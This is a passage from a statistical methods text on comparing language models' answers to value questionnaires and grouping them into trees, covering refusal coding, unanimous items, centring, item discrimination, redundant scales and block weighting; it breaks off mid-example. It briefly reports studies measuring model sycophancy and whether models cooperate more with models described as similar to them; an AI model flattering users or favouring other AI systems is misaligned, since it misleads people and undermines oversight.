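The clearest solution is to build one tree from refusals and another from answers. For the refusal tree, the researcher codes each item as answered or refused and ignores the content of the answer. For the answer tree, the researcher compares each pair on the items that both models answered and reports how many there were. P, Q and S would give this table:

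| Pair | Refusal distance | Answer distance | Items both answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| P–Q | 0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| P–S | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| Q–S | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2 |

P and Q have similar refusal patterns but disagree when they answer. The last column shows that two items are too few to support the answer tree.

When refusals are rare, measuring the distance between two models as the share of items that only one of them refuses makes all models look alike on the refusal tree. Two models that each refuse five items out of a hundred, with none in common, would be only 0.1 apart. The Jaccard distance avoids this by dividing the number of items that exactly one model refuses by the number that at least one refuses. For these two models it is 10/10, or 1. The Jaccard distance is unstable when models refuse only one or two items each, so researchers should report the number of refusals with it.

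The researcher should set a minimum number of shared items for the answer tree before looking at the groups. If two models truly disagree on 30% of items, the standard error of their measured distance is about 0.14 with 10 shared items, 0.08 with 30 and 0.05 with 100. If a model shares too few items with the others, the researcher can leave it off the answer tree, report the omission, and keep it on the refusal tree. If some pairs share far more items than others, the researcher can adapt a check by Kumagae and Kaneko by randomly deleting answers until every pair shares the same number of items, rebuilding the tree, and repeating many times. A group that depends on one pair's few shared items will often be missing from the rebuilt trees.

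Explicit refusals, blank replies and unreadable replies should have separate codes in the raw data. A blank may come from a technical fault, and asking again may fix it. Asking in a second language, or with more background, shows whether a refusal group depends on how the question is asked. A researcher who needs a single tree can still combine the two distances by giving all refusals together a stated weight, so that readers can see how much of a branch comes from refusals.

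## Questions that nearly every model answers alike

Almost every language model gives the same answer when asked whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian. A question set with many such items suffers from a ceiling effect, meaning that the models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, calls this loss of range "saturation" and notes that it can also happen away from the top of a scale. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) found many saturated items in tests of knowledge and reasoning, where saturated items are those that have become too easy. Questions about values often have no right answer, and knowing that all models answer a question alike can be useful. How unanimous items affect a tree of models depends on the distance measure the researcher uses.

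### Shares of items and correlations

Suppose the researcher in the invented example of developers A and B keeps the six size items and four developer items and adds 90 items that all four models answer alike.

| Pair | In common | Ten contested items | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1–B1 and A2–B2 | size | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| A1–A2 and B1–B2 | developer | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| A1–B2 and A2–B1 | neither | 1.0 | 0.10 |

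Every distance shrinks to a tenth, so the same models join in the same order and only the heights of the branches change. In general, if u is the share of unanimous items,

distance on all items = (1 − u) × distance on the contested items

When nearly every model gives the same answers to 90 of 100 questions, the models look almost interchangeable. That impression is correct if the 100 questions represent what people ask, but misleading if the researcher added the 90 easy ones to make the set longer.

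Unanimous items shrink all distances equally only if every model answers every item. If A1 declined 45 of the 90 unanimous items and the researcher compared each pair on the items both had answered, A1's distances would be based on 55 items instead of 100 and would be almost twice as large, even though A1 disagreed with the other models no more often. Items with a single dissenter also affect distances unevenly. They move that model away from all the others without changing the distances among the rest, so enough of them will put it on its own branch.

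Correlation responds to agreement in a different way. Suppose each question has four options, one for each of four values, and a model's profile lists how often it picks each value. Models F1 and F2 both have the profile (41, 29, 21, 9), in percent, and models G1 and G2 both have (39, 31, 19, 11). All four models put the values in the same order. Subtracting the mean of 25 gives (16, 4, −4, −16) for the F models and (14, 6, −6, −14) for the G models, and the correlation between an F and a G model is

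(16×14 + 4×6 + 4×6 + 16×14) / √(544 × 464) = 496 / 502.4 ≈ 0.99

where 544 and 464 are the sums of the squares in each list. The pattern that all four models share pushes every pair towards 1.

Centring removes the shared pattern. The researcher averages each value across the models, here (40, 30, 20, 10), and subtracts those averages from every profile.

| | F1 and F2 | G1 and G2 |
|---|---|---|
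| Original profile | 41, 29, 21, 9 | 39, 31, 19, 11 |
| After centring | +1, −1, +1, −1 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |

The correlation is now +1 within each pair and −1 between an F and a G model.

The correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 in VALACT-15K could hide differences of this kind. Huang and colleagues subtracted the same 10% from every score, which can't change a correlation. To remove the shared pattern, they would have had to subtract a separate average for each value.

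### What centring magnifies

A correlation of −1 makes the F and G models look like opposites, though their profiles differ by only two percentage points on each value. Centred correlations measure the direction in which a model differs from the average, but not by how much.

If two more models join the comparison, H with the profile (50, 20, 30, 0) and J with (30, 40, 10, 20), the average stays at (40, 30, 20, 10). H differs from the average by (+10, −10, +10, −10), so it correlates at +1 with the F models, although it is nine points away from them on every value. The F and G models still correlate at −1, although they are only two points apart on every value. Straight-line distance avoids this problem, since it is 4 between an F and a G model and 18 between an F model and H. Centring does not change this distance, because subtracting one profile from the other cancels the average.

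With only two models, centring always gives a correlation of −1 unless their profiles are identical, because the models lie equally far from their average on opposite sides. The average also depends on which models the researcher included, so if five of six come from one company, the "shared pattern" is mostly that company's.

Random variation causes more trouble. If each answer were an independent draw, a value picked 40% of the time would have a standard error of 4.9 percentage points after 100 answers and 0.5 points after 10,000. With 100 answers, the one-point departures in the example would be too small to detect. Four copies of a single model would also differ by a few points each, and after centring, some could correlate strongly and others could look like opposites. A program given these correlations would draw a tree with clear branches, even though the differences between the copies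 were due to chance.

The researcher can guard against this by running every model at least twice, centring all the runs together and treating each run as a separate model. If each model's runs join first in the tree, the remaining differences between models are larger than the variation between runs of the same model. If runs of different models mix, the centred tree is useless and the raw correlation of 0.99 was the better summary.

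### Agreement in totals, disagreement on items

As with the regional percentages in *CCD-Bench*, matching totals can hide disagreement on single questions. F1 and F2 have identical profiles and a correlation of exactly 1, but if their picks were unrelated, they would agree on

0.41² + 0.29² + 0.21² + 0.09² ≈ 0.30

or about 30% of the questions, and give different advice on the other 70%. The same can happen when a researcher condenses thousands of answers into ten value scores. One model might favour security in questions about careers and independence in questions about family, and another the reverse, and both would end up with the same totals. Averaging over different kinds of task has a similar cost. As Chetvergov and colleagues point out, a combined profile hides which task produced a shift.

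In *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3 received almost the same scores on Schwartz's values when tested on a fixed set of items. They differed more clearly on items that a program kept revising as the models changed. The fixed set may be an example of questions that nearly every model answers alike, although its items could also have been too easy.

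Comparing models item by item would reveal such disagreements, but random variation affects single items more than it affects averages. A model that answers yes to a question 70% of the time will give different answers in 42% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so two models that disagree on 42% of such items may have exactly the same tendencies. Before counting an item as contested, a researcher needs to know how much each model's answers to it vary.

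### Item discrimination

Item discrimination measures how much the models differ on an item compared with how much each one varies between repeated runs:

discrimination = r × V_between / V_repeat

Here r is the number of times each model answered the item, V_between is the variance of the models' average answers, and V_repeat is the variance of one model's repeated answers, averaged over the models. This is the F ratio. It is around 1 when the models have the same underlying tendency and rises the more their tendencies differ. The table shows how often each of four models answered yes in ten runs.

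| Item | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two against two | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| All undecided | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| One dissenter | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Unanimous | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

No model ever changed its answer on the last two items, so V_repeat would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. The table therefore uses a minimum of 0.025 for V_repeat, the value it would have if one of the forty answers had been different.

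The undecided item shows why a researcher shouldn't screen items on single answers. In any one run, the four models would probably split, and the item would look contested. The item with one dissenter shows the advantage of a ratio over a plain measure of spread. Among twenty models, one dissenter on a yes/no item produces a variance of about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for an even split. A strict cut-off on variance would remove every item on which only one model disagrees, making an unusual model look ordinary.

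To screen a question set, the researcher asks every model each question about ten times, varying the wording and the order of the options. Repeating an identical prompt at temperature zero would make V_repeat far too small, because models are nearly deterministic at that setting. For each question, the researcher then pools all the answers, randomly reassigns them to the models many times, and keeps the question if its discrimination with the original answers is higher than in 99% of these shuffles. Of a thousand questions with no real differences between models, about ten will still pass. The researcher should ignore the developers' names when choosing questions, because keeping those that separate companies would produce company groups by design.

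The researcher should also select items on half of the runs and calculate the distances from the other half. Otherwise the chance results that got an item selected will also affect the tree. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) split his data this way when he tried to identify 94 models from their one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound". With two answers to each of ten questions, he identified the right model 81.1% of the time using selected questions and 67.5% using random ones. The advantage was 23 percentage points with five questions and only 4 with twenty-five, so selection matters most when the set is short.

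The selected questions were less stable. When Parikh swapped the halves, only four of the first ten choices (bird, dessert, landmark and reptile) stayed the same. Many of the questions carried similar information, so chance determined which were selected. A researcher who screens a values questionnaire can likewise expect a somewhat different list of "best" items each time, and should not give much weight to any one item. Parikh also expects the advantage to be smaller for models outside his sample.

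Parikh's data also show that nearly unanimous questions can still separate models. Most models give the same few words, but a model that answers "petrichor" where most answer "lavender" tends to do so again. Forty answers identified the right model 92% of the time when compared with how often each model gave each answer, and 76% of the time when compared only with each model's most common answer. A researcher who records only the most common answer to each question may therefore treat a question as unanimous when some models regularly answer it differently.

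Adaptive tests use a related measure, Fisher information. *Raising the Bar* (2024), which tests how well models conform to human values, uses it to choose each model's next item. An item's Fisher information is c² × p × (1 − p), where c is the item's discrimination, estimated by a statistical model of the answers, and p is the probability that the model being tested gives the conforming answer. The information is 0.25c² at p = 0.5 and about 0.01c² at p = 0.99, so one uncertain item gives about as much information as 25 nearly certain ones with the same discrimination. Choosing items this way works well for placing models on a single scale. As with adaptively chosen preference pairs, it suits a tree less well, because the models may answer different items.

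### Experiments on choosing questions

In *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of questions affects a comparison of models whose true differences are known. They made 50 variants of Meta's Llama 2 by training small add-ons to it on material from Yahoo! Answers, a question-and-answer site. For half of the variants, the training material included some about politics and government, as a stand-in for sensitive data. For the other half, it included none.

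They then asked the variants two kinds of questions. "Sensitive" questions came from the politics category, and "orthogonal" ones from categories that none of the variants had been trained on. An embedding program turned each reply into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts. Helm and colleagues used these lists to calculate the distances between variants, placed the variants on a map, and trained a classifier to predict from the map which ones had been trained on political material. The classifier did about as well with ten sensitive questions as with fifty orthogonal ones.

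The right questions therefore let the classifier separate the variants equally well with a fifth as many queries. With enough orthogonal questions, the classifier still beat chance, so training on politics apparently changed how the variants wrote about other subjects too. This is an early result from small variants of one model, with a single reply to each question. The researchers also knew in advance which topic separated the variants, which someone comparing the values of models from ten companies usually doesn't know.

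Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, tried to find the useful questions from the replies alone. They describe the difference between two models' replies to a question as a sum over a few directions, such as exposure to political material. Each direction contributes the question's weight in that direction multiplied by how far apart the two models are in it. A question with zero weight in every direction can't help separate the models. If 70% of the questions in a pool have zero weight in a given direction, ten random questions will all have zero weight in it about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

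The weights are estimated from a table with a row for each question and a column for each pair of models. Each cell holds the difference between the pair's replies to that question. A singular value decomposition, which finds the strongest patterns in a table, then shows which questions separate the models most. This step doesn't use the labels that the classifier later predicts.

One of their three tests involved something close to a difference in values. They set up 100 versions of a Mistral model with different instructions, and gave half of them an extra sentence saying to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. This preference should show in responses to requests for recommendations but not in answers to factual questions. The other tests concerned training on political material and access to restricted company documents. In all three, questions with high estimated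 weights gave the fewest errors, followed by a random mix, then questions with low weights. The effect was largest for the restricted documents, where ten high-weight questions brought the error close to zero, while twenty low-weight ones left it above 10%.

The method recovered the intended division of the questions only weakly, partly because nearly every question carried some information, including those meant to carry none. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.15 and 0.18. In the test with restricted documents, the program also merged questions about finance and staff into one direction, although the researchers had designed them as two. This merging does little harm to a classifier that only has to detect access to restricted documents, but a tree could lose a whole grouping if the questions behind it load mainly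 on a weaker direction and drop out.

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdAEM* that generic questions measure only the values that models share, so they use a program to write new questions on which models disagree. The program starts from about 1,500 general questions, such as whether a country needs a better migration policy. Language models add a specific legal, cultural or historical fact to each topic and write narrower yes/no questions about it. A question scores highly if models make different points and express different values in their answers. The program returns most often to topics whose questions have scored well, but it also gives a bonus to topics it has rarely tried.

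*AdAEM* used a program to search for questions that models answer differently, which produced 12,310 questions covering 106 countries. The questions were tuned to separate the nine models listed for the final scoring, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they may separate newer models less well. Because the program searched for differences, clearer differences on these questions don't mean that the models differ more than people had thought.

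### The cost of screening for disagreement

Screening gives a clearer tree but loses the estimate of how much the models differ overall. In the example with 100 items, a hospital that replaced A1 with B1 would get different advice on 4% of questions. After screening, the distance is 0.4, so a reader who didn't know that 90 items had been dropped would expect different advice on 40% of questions.

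The bias also affects conclusions about single companies. The high-disagreement set that Zhang and colleagues used contains about a tenth of the more than 410,000 value trade-offs they generated. They had three language models judge whether replies from five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. All five passed on 76.1% of randomly chosen trade-offs but on only 39.3% of the high-disagreement ones. The high-disagreement set is better for finding gaps in the rules, which was the study's aim, but its pass rate would greatly underestimate how often OpenAI's models follow the rules, even within this pool of deliberately difficult requests.

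A reader can sometimes recover the distance over the full set of items by multiplying the screened distance by the share of items kept. In the example, 0.4 × 10/100 gives 0.04. This works only if all the models answered every dropped item the same way. If A1 and B1 had disagreed on 5% of the 90 dropped items, their true distance would be 0.085, more than twice the reconstructed figure.

Anyone who publishes a tree should therefore report the share of unanimous items, the rule for calling an item unanimous, and the distances before and after screening. They should also report the number of models, because unanimity gets rarer as a sample grows. If each model independently departs from the usual answer on 5% of items, five models will all give the usual answer on 77% of items, but twenty models will do so on only 36%.

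Comparing the two trees also checks the screening. If every model answered every item and the distance is the share of items answered differently, removing strictly unanimous items can't change which models join first. If the tree does change, the screening also removed items that some models answered differently, and the researcher should look at those items before choosing between the trees.

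## Repeated questions and the weight of each theme

Repeating a contested item, unlike adding a unanimous one, can change which models join first. Suppose the researcher in the four-model example adds a paraphrase of each of the four developer items to the original six size items and four developer items, and every model answers each paraphrase as it answered the original. Eight of the 14 items now separate the developers.

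| Pair | In common | Original ten items | With four paraphrases | Half the weight to each theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1–B1 and A2–B2 | size | 0.40 | 8/14 ≈ 0.57 | 0.5 |
| A1–A2 and B1–B2 | developer | 0.60 | 6/14 ≈ 0.43 | 0.5 |
| A1–B2 and A2–B1 | neither | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The tree now groups the models by developer instead of size, although the researcher has learned nothing new about them. An obvious correction is to give each theme half the weight, however many items it has, but that produces the same tie as five items of each kind. The models divide by size on one theme and by developer on the other, and the researcher has to decide which theme matters more on grounds other than the answers, such as how often patients ask about each theme.

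### Five scales for sycophancy

Dusan Bosnjakovic's study of developers, *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, shows how repeated themes can strengthen a result. He gave up to 18 models short passages with a blank to fill. Each blank had five options, scored from 1 to 5 on a scale for one kind of behaviour. On 14 of the scales, one end is a defined fault, such as overconfidence or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). He averaged the scores by company and ranked the five companies that had results on every scale.

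To measure how well the 14 rankings agree, he used Kendall's W:

W = 12 × Σ(Rⱼ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of scales, n the number of companies, Rⱼ the sum of company j's ranks and R̄ the average of those sums. The significance test uses χ² = m(n − 1)W, so the same W counts as stronger evidence when there are more scales. W was 0.527, with a p-value of 0.000006. Anthropic had the fewest faults on average and Meta the most.

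The test treats every scale as separate evidence, so one ranking copied 14 times would give a W of 1 and a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion. Five of the 14 scales concern sycophancy, and another two both measure false balance, the fault of giving both sides equal weight when the evidence favours one. Bosnjakovic nonetheless describes his scales as having little content in common.

Anyone can repeat the test using the ranks in his paper. The nine-scale figures below come from repeating it and are not in the paper. They include only one of the five sycophancy scales, Moral Sycophancy, and one of the two false-balance scales.

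| | 14 scales | Nine scales |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, mean rank | 1.64 | 1.89 |
| OpenAI, mean rank | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| Mistral, mean rank | 2.79 | 2.56 |
| Google, mean rank | 3.79 | 3.67 |
| Meta, mean rank | 4.50 | 4.56 |
| W | 0.527 | 0.474 |
| χ² | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| p | 0.000006 | 0.002 |

The order of the companies stays the same, but the p-value is about 300 times as large, mostly because there are fewer scales. Keeping a different sycophancy scale gives a W between 0.43 and 0.50 and a p-value between 0.001 and 0.004. Anthropic always ranks first and Meta last, but with two of the scales Mistral ranks just ahead of OpenAI.

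Counting sycophancy only once may be too strict, because the five sycophancy rankings overlap more than the rest but aren't copies. By the same kind of recalculation, they correlate with one another at 0.64 on average, compared with 0.38 for the other eight scales. The second false-balance scale isn't a copy either, because Bosnjakovic reversed the scale and used new passages. It ranked the companies in exactly the same order, which suggests that the false-balance ranking is reliable but adds no evidence about any other fault.

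Bosnjakovic discusses repeated measurement of models, not themes. Each company's several hundred answers per scale come from only three or four models, and he warns that this makes the p-values for comparisons between companies too low. He also reports that one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, largely accounts for Meta's position. Without it, Meta would move from fifth to third on Emotional Sycophancy and False Balance.

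The same problem affects W. A weak model can pull its company down on every scale, so the rankings might agree even if the models were assigned to companies at random. Shuffling the models among the companies many times and recalculating W each time would show how much agreement to expect from random assignment alone.

Three other scales measured the direction of a model's opinions, with no right or wrong end. On these, W was 0.289 and the p-value 0.48. Bosnjakovic concludes that the companies differ consistently in their faults but not in their ideological lean. The ranks on these three scales show no sign of agreement, but three scales are too few to rule it out. Even if the three agreed as closely as the 14 do, W would be about 0.66 and the p-value about 0.09.

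### Similar wording and similar answers

*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) defines redundant items in two ways. Two items may have similar text, or they may rank the models similarly.

The simplest measure of text similarity is the number of words two items share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compares whole questionnaires this way, after removing common words and endings such as "-ing". It uses the highest score among all pairs of items, because an average could hide a single near-copy.

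Counting shared words can miss a paraphrase. Ignoring "the" and "should", "The state should raise the minimum wage" and "The state should raise the retirement age" share two of their six distinct words, so they score 0.33. "Employers must pay a higher hourly floor" scores 0 against the minimum-wage item, although it means almost the same thing.

Embeddings work better for paraphrases. AI-GENIE, a method for developing questionnaires with language models, uses them to find overlapping items. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (2026) describes how the method removes such items until each remaining one contributes something distinct.

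Such a procedure can also unbalance a questionnaire. Song and colleagues measured the similarity of items in the PVQ-40. Items within stimulation and within hedonism were the most alike, while items within security were no more alike than items on different values. A fixed cut-off would therefore tend to remove stimulation and hedonism items and leave security with a larger share of the total. *What Reaches Expert Review?* (2026) also notes that automatic removal changes which items experts review. Someone should read each flagged pair before deleting either item.

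Similar answers are harder to interpret. In the four-model example, all four developer items correlate perfectly across the models. If they are all about a minimum wage, the researcher should count them as one item. But if they cover wages, nuclear power, abortion and immigration, the companies disagree on four separate subjects, and dropping three items would discard evidence. The correlation is 1 either way, so the researcher also has to look at the subject matter.

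Correlations between items are also unreliable when there are few models. With 12 models, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. Forty items form 780 pairs, and even if no items were related, about nine pairs would correlate more strongly than 0.7, positively or negatively. The problem is worse if several of the 12 are versions of the same model.

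When two items are repeats, averaging them is usually better than deleting one, because the average contains less noise. A researcher who needs a shorter set can reasonably keep the item that best predicts the others. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) argues that a highly redundant test can still be a good representative of the tests it overlaps with.

### Weights for whole blocks

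Instead of removing items, the researcher can sort them into blocks by theme and fix the weight of each block:

distance = W₁D₁ + W₂D₂ + … + W_BD_B

D₁ is the average disagreement on the items in the first block, and the weights W add up to 1. Each item's weight is its block's weight divided by the number of items in the block, so adding a paraphrase doesn't increase the theme's weight.

The result still depends on how the researcher divides the scales into blocks. If each of Bosnjakovic's 14 scales is a block with equal weight, sycophancy accounts for 5/14 of the distance, or 36%. If the five sycophancy scales form one block and the two false-balance scales form another, sycophancy's share falls to 1/9, or 11%. Small blocks also make the distance sensitive to single answers. If two blocks have equal weight and one contains a single item, one stray answer to that item changes the distance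 by 0.5.

Even blocks with different names can measure the same thing. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, emotions and other subjects. They excluded two overlapping questionnaires and reduced each of the rest to one standardised score per model, so a long questionnaire counted no more than a short one. In a principal component analysis, one direction still explained 47.1% of the variation, and the next two explained 12.0% and 6.8%.

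Part of this direction seems to reflect how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily experiences. Models at the same end also tended to give less socially approved answers. A tree built from the 45 scores would therefore depend heavily on these tendencies and might not group the models by company. The whole sample spans 18.4 points along this direction, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro are 11.8 points apart, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro are 13.1 apart.

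### The effective number of items

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) measure this kind of overlap by the effective number of dimensions:

effective number = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction from a principal component analysis. The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and K if it is spread equally over K directions. The percentages from Plisiecki and colleagues give a result of about 4 for their 45 questionnaires.

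Sha and Zhao found an effective number of 1.7 for the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by ability. Two of the six tests correlated at 0.96, so the overall ranking counted nearly the same ability twice. When Sha and Zhao varied the tests' weights at random, a different model came first 38% of the time. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) reports an effective number of 7.1 for 31 tests of 49 models.

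This number is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which theme dominates. In the four-model example, it is 10²/(6² + 4²) ≈ 1.92 for the original ten items and 14²/(6² + 8²) = 1.96 after the researcher adds the four paraphrases. The question set looks slightly more varied, even though the researcher has only repeated questions and the tree has changed completely.

A high effective number can also come from noise. Sha and Zhao's formula for random answers gives an effective number of about TN/(T + N) for T items and N models. With 200 items and 12 models, this is 11.3, so a questionnaire with no real structure would look very broad. They treat the effective number as an upper limit and recommend recalculating it as the models change.

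### Correcting for correlated items

Multiple factor analysis is a compromise between weighting all items equally and weighting all blocks equally. It runs a principal component analysis on each block and gives every item in the block the weight 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the variance along the block's first principal component. It then analyses all the weighted blocks together.

Suppose every item has a variance of 1. A block of eight identical items has a λ₁ of 8, so together they count as one item. A block of eight unrelated items has a λ₁ of 1, so it keeps the weight of all eight. A broad block can therefore contribute more than a narrow one, but no single theme within a block can dominate. In the four-model example, this weighting again gives a tie between size and developer.

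The method does not correct for overlap between blocks, so five sycophancy blocks would count five times. It also gives too little weight to blocks of unrelated items when there are few models. Twelve models can vary along at most 11 directions, so the strongest direction in a block of 40 items must have a variation of at least 40/11, or about 3.6, even if the items are unrelated. A block of 40 unrelated items would therefore get less than a third of the weight it should have.

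The Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, corrects for correlations between individual items:

distance² = (x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)

Here x and y are the profiles of two models, and S is a table of how the items vary together. Suppose two items each have a variance of 1 and correlate at r, and two models differ by δ in the same direction on both items. The squared distance between the models is then 2δ²/(1 + r). This is 2δ² if the items are uncorrelated and close to δ² if they are near-copies, so two near-copies count as about one item.

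If the models differ in opposite directions on the two items, the squared distance is 2δ²/(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.9, that is 20δ², compared with 1.05δ² for differences in the same direction. When the two items are paraphrases, differences in opposite directions are probably noise, so the formula magnifies the least reliable part of the data.

A more basic problem arises when there are at least as many items as models. *High dimensionality* (2019) explains that, under the Mahalanobis distance, the points then lie at the corners of a regular simplex, the general version of an equilateral triangle, so every pair is equally far apart. Abramson and Goldstein prove the underlying geometric result in *A Statistical Characterization of Regular Simplices*. Seventeen models would normally have 136 identical distances, which give no basis for a tree. The groups disappear because every direction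 of difference is treated equally, as in the ugly duckling theorem.

Researchers can avoid this by partly ignoring the correlations:

S* = (1 − λ)S + λ × diag(S)

In this formula, λ is a number from 0 to 1, and diag(S) keeps the variance of each item but sets the covariances between items to zero. Setting λ to 1 ignores the correlations, and setting it to 0 brings back the equal distances. The choice of λ is another decision about weights. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016), a paper on recordings of brain activity, recommends this adjustment even when there are more measurements than variables.

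That paper estimates S from random variation in the recordings rather than from differences between the conditions it compares. A researcher could similarly estimate S from repeated runs of the same models, which can provide plenty of data even when there are few models. This would correct for correlated random errors between items, but not for a theme with too many questions.

### Weights fitted to the tree

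None of these methods uses the tree to set the weights. Biologists sometimes do, because some traits are misleading about descent. For example, wings evolved separately in birds and bats, so having wings doesn't make them close relatives. In 1969, James Farris proposed building a tree with equal weights, reducing the weight of traits that fit it badly, rebuilding the tree with the new weights, and repeating the last two steps until nothing changes.

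For the original ten items in the four-model example, this method starts with the tree that divides the models by size. Each size item fits that tree with one change of answer, while each developer item needs two. If a developer item therefore gets half the weight of a size item, the size items have 6/(6 + 2), or 75%, of the total weight. The division by size then looks clear, even though only six of the ten items support it, because the distance between models of the same size falls from 0.4 to 0.25 and the distance between models from the same developer rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

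Pablo Goloboff's implied weighting, from 1993, calculates the weights while searching for the tree. *Phylogenetic analysis of a new morphological dataset elucidates the evolutionary history*, a study of crocodiles and their relatives, gives the formula:

weight = k / (h + k)

Here h measures how badly a trait fits the tree, and k controls how severe the penalty is. With k = 3, an item that needs one extra change has a weight of 0.75. The method selects the tree with the highest total weight. For the original ten items, the size tree scores 6 + 4 × 0.75 = 9 and the developer tree 4 + 6 × 0.75 = 8.5. With the paraphrases, the size tree scores 12 and the developer tree 12.5, so the repeated items change which tree is selected even when items are weighted by fit.

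Statisticians have developed similar methods for general use. De Soete, DeSarbo and Carroll, in *Optimal variable weighting for hierarchical clustering*, estimate the tree and the weights together so that the distances fit the tree as closely as possible. Makarenkov and Legendre (2001), in *Optimal Variable Weighting for Ultrametric and Additive Trees and K-means Partitioning*, extended the approach to another kind of grouping. In the four-model example, giving all the weight to the size items produces distances of 0 and 1 that fit a tree perfectly. Giving all the weight to the developer items fits a different tree equally well, so closeness of fit is no reason to prefer either weighting.

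Biologists disagree about when fitted weights help. *Phylogeny of Paleozoic limbed vertebrates reassessed through revision and expansion* calls the reasoning behind them circular but accepts that the method outperforms others when its assumptions hold. One assumption is that many traits fit the tree without conflict. The study judged that its data did not meet the assumptions and did not use the method. *Information in morphological characters* cites a simulation study by Congreve and Lamsdell in which implied weighting increased the number of both correct and incorrect branches.

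The case for fitted weights is much weaker for a tree of values than for a tree of species. A tree of species is supposed to recover their history, so a trait that conflicts with the true tree is misleading. Language models can differ by size on one subject and by developer on another, and reducing the weight of either subject because it conflicts with the tree hides a real difference.

Equal weights also involve an assumption, which *A new perspective on Icriomastax*, a study of crane flies, notes is that every trait is equally reliable. The study therefore built trees with equal weights and with 11 different values of k. Researchers who compare language models could likewise choose several sets of block weights before seeing the answers, draw a tree for each, and report the weight at which the groups change. In the four-model example, the groups change when the developer block has half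 the total weight.

### Planning a question set by theme

Researchers can avoid some of these corrections by deciding how many items each theme will have before writing them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied whether models cooperate more when told that they are similar. To avoid defining similarity too narrowly, they chose seven whole tests to cover the five broad categories of values in *Values in the Wild*: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

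They then compared five models on four of the tests, using 150 questions from each. How often the models agreed depended mostly on the test. They agreed at least 62% of the time on the tests about moral choices, personality and decision theory, but much less often on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Covering all five categories did not determine how much each test should count. The average similarity between two models would depend heavily on the weight given to the academic test, even though disagreement on that test mainly reflects knowledge and reasoning rather than values.

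For *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) wrote 140 moral statements using a later version of Schwartz's theory with 19 values. Each statement has one main value, and two experts checked that the set covered every region of the theory. Twelve models and 35 people then sorted the statements into nine columns by priority, with a fixed number in each column, so no model or person could rate everything as important.

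The finished set is still uneven. If all 19 values had equal shares, each would have about seven statements.

| Value | Statements |
|---|---|
| Universalism: concern for all people | 42 |
| Benevolence: caring for people close to oneself | 18 |
| Tradition | 10 |
| Security of society | 10 |
| Hedonism | 1 |
| Stimulation | 0 |
| Power over resources | 0 |
| Humility | 0 |

Zheng and colleagues compared the models with people and did not build a tree of models. In a tree built from the sorted statements, those under concern for all people would make up 30% of the item-by-item comparisons. Several of these statements cover similar subjects. One is that people with more resources have a duty to help those who are struggling, and another is that a society with widespread hunger and homelessness is failing morally.

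Because Zheng and colleagues published the counts, a researcher can correct some of the imbalance by giving equal weight to each of the 16 values that have statements. The single statement about hedonism would then count 42 times as much as each statement about concern for all people, and the measure of a model's attitude to pleasure would depend on one answer. Writing more statements about hedonism would be a better solution. The three missing values also need new statements, since weighting cannot show how models differ on values that the set leaves out.

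## Testing whether the groups survive other questions

The researcher could have written many other question sets. The table lists five tests that help show how much the groups in a tree depend on the set used, ordered from the smallest change to the largest.

| Test | What the researcher changes | Groups it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | the answers, with the same items | those due to random variation in the answers |
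| Item bootstrap | how often each item counts | those that rest on a few items |
| Split halves | which half of the items to use | those that rest on a few items |
| Leaving out one block | one theme, which drops out | those that rest on a single theme |
| Second instrument | all the items | those peculiar to the original set |

Of the five tests, only a second questionnaire uses questions from outside the original set, so a group can pass the other four and still disappear when the questions cover a different subject.

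### Scoring the agreement between trees

All five tests produce new trees, so the researcher needs a number for how well two trees agree. One way is to cut each tree at a chosen height, which divides the models into groups, and compare the groups with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The index works on pairs of models:

ARI = (T − E) / (M − E)

T is the number of pairs that share a group in both groupings. Of the N pairs, g share a group in one grouping and h share a group in the other. The overlap expected by chance is E = g × h / N, and the highest possible score is M = (g + h) / 2.

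Suppose one question set groups six models by developer, as A1, A2, A3 and B1, B2, B3, and another set moves A3 in with B's models. Then g is 6, h is 7 and N is 15. Four pairs stay together in both groupings, so

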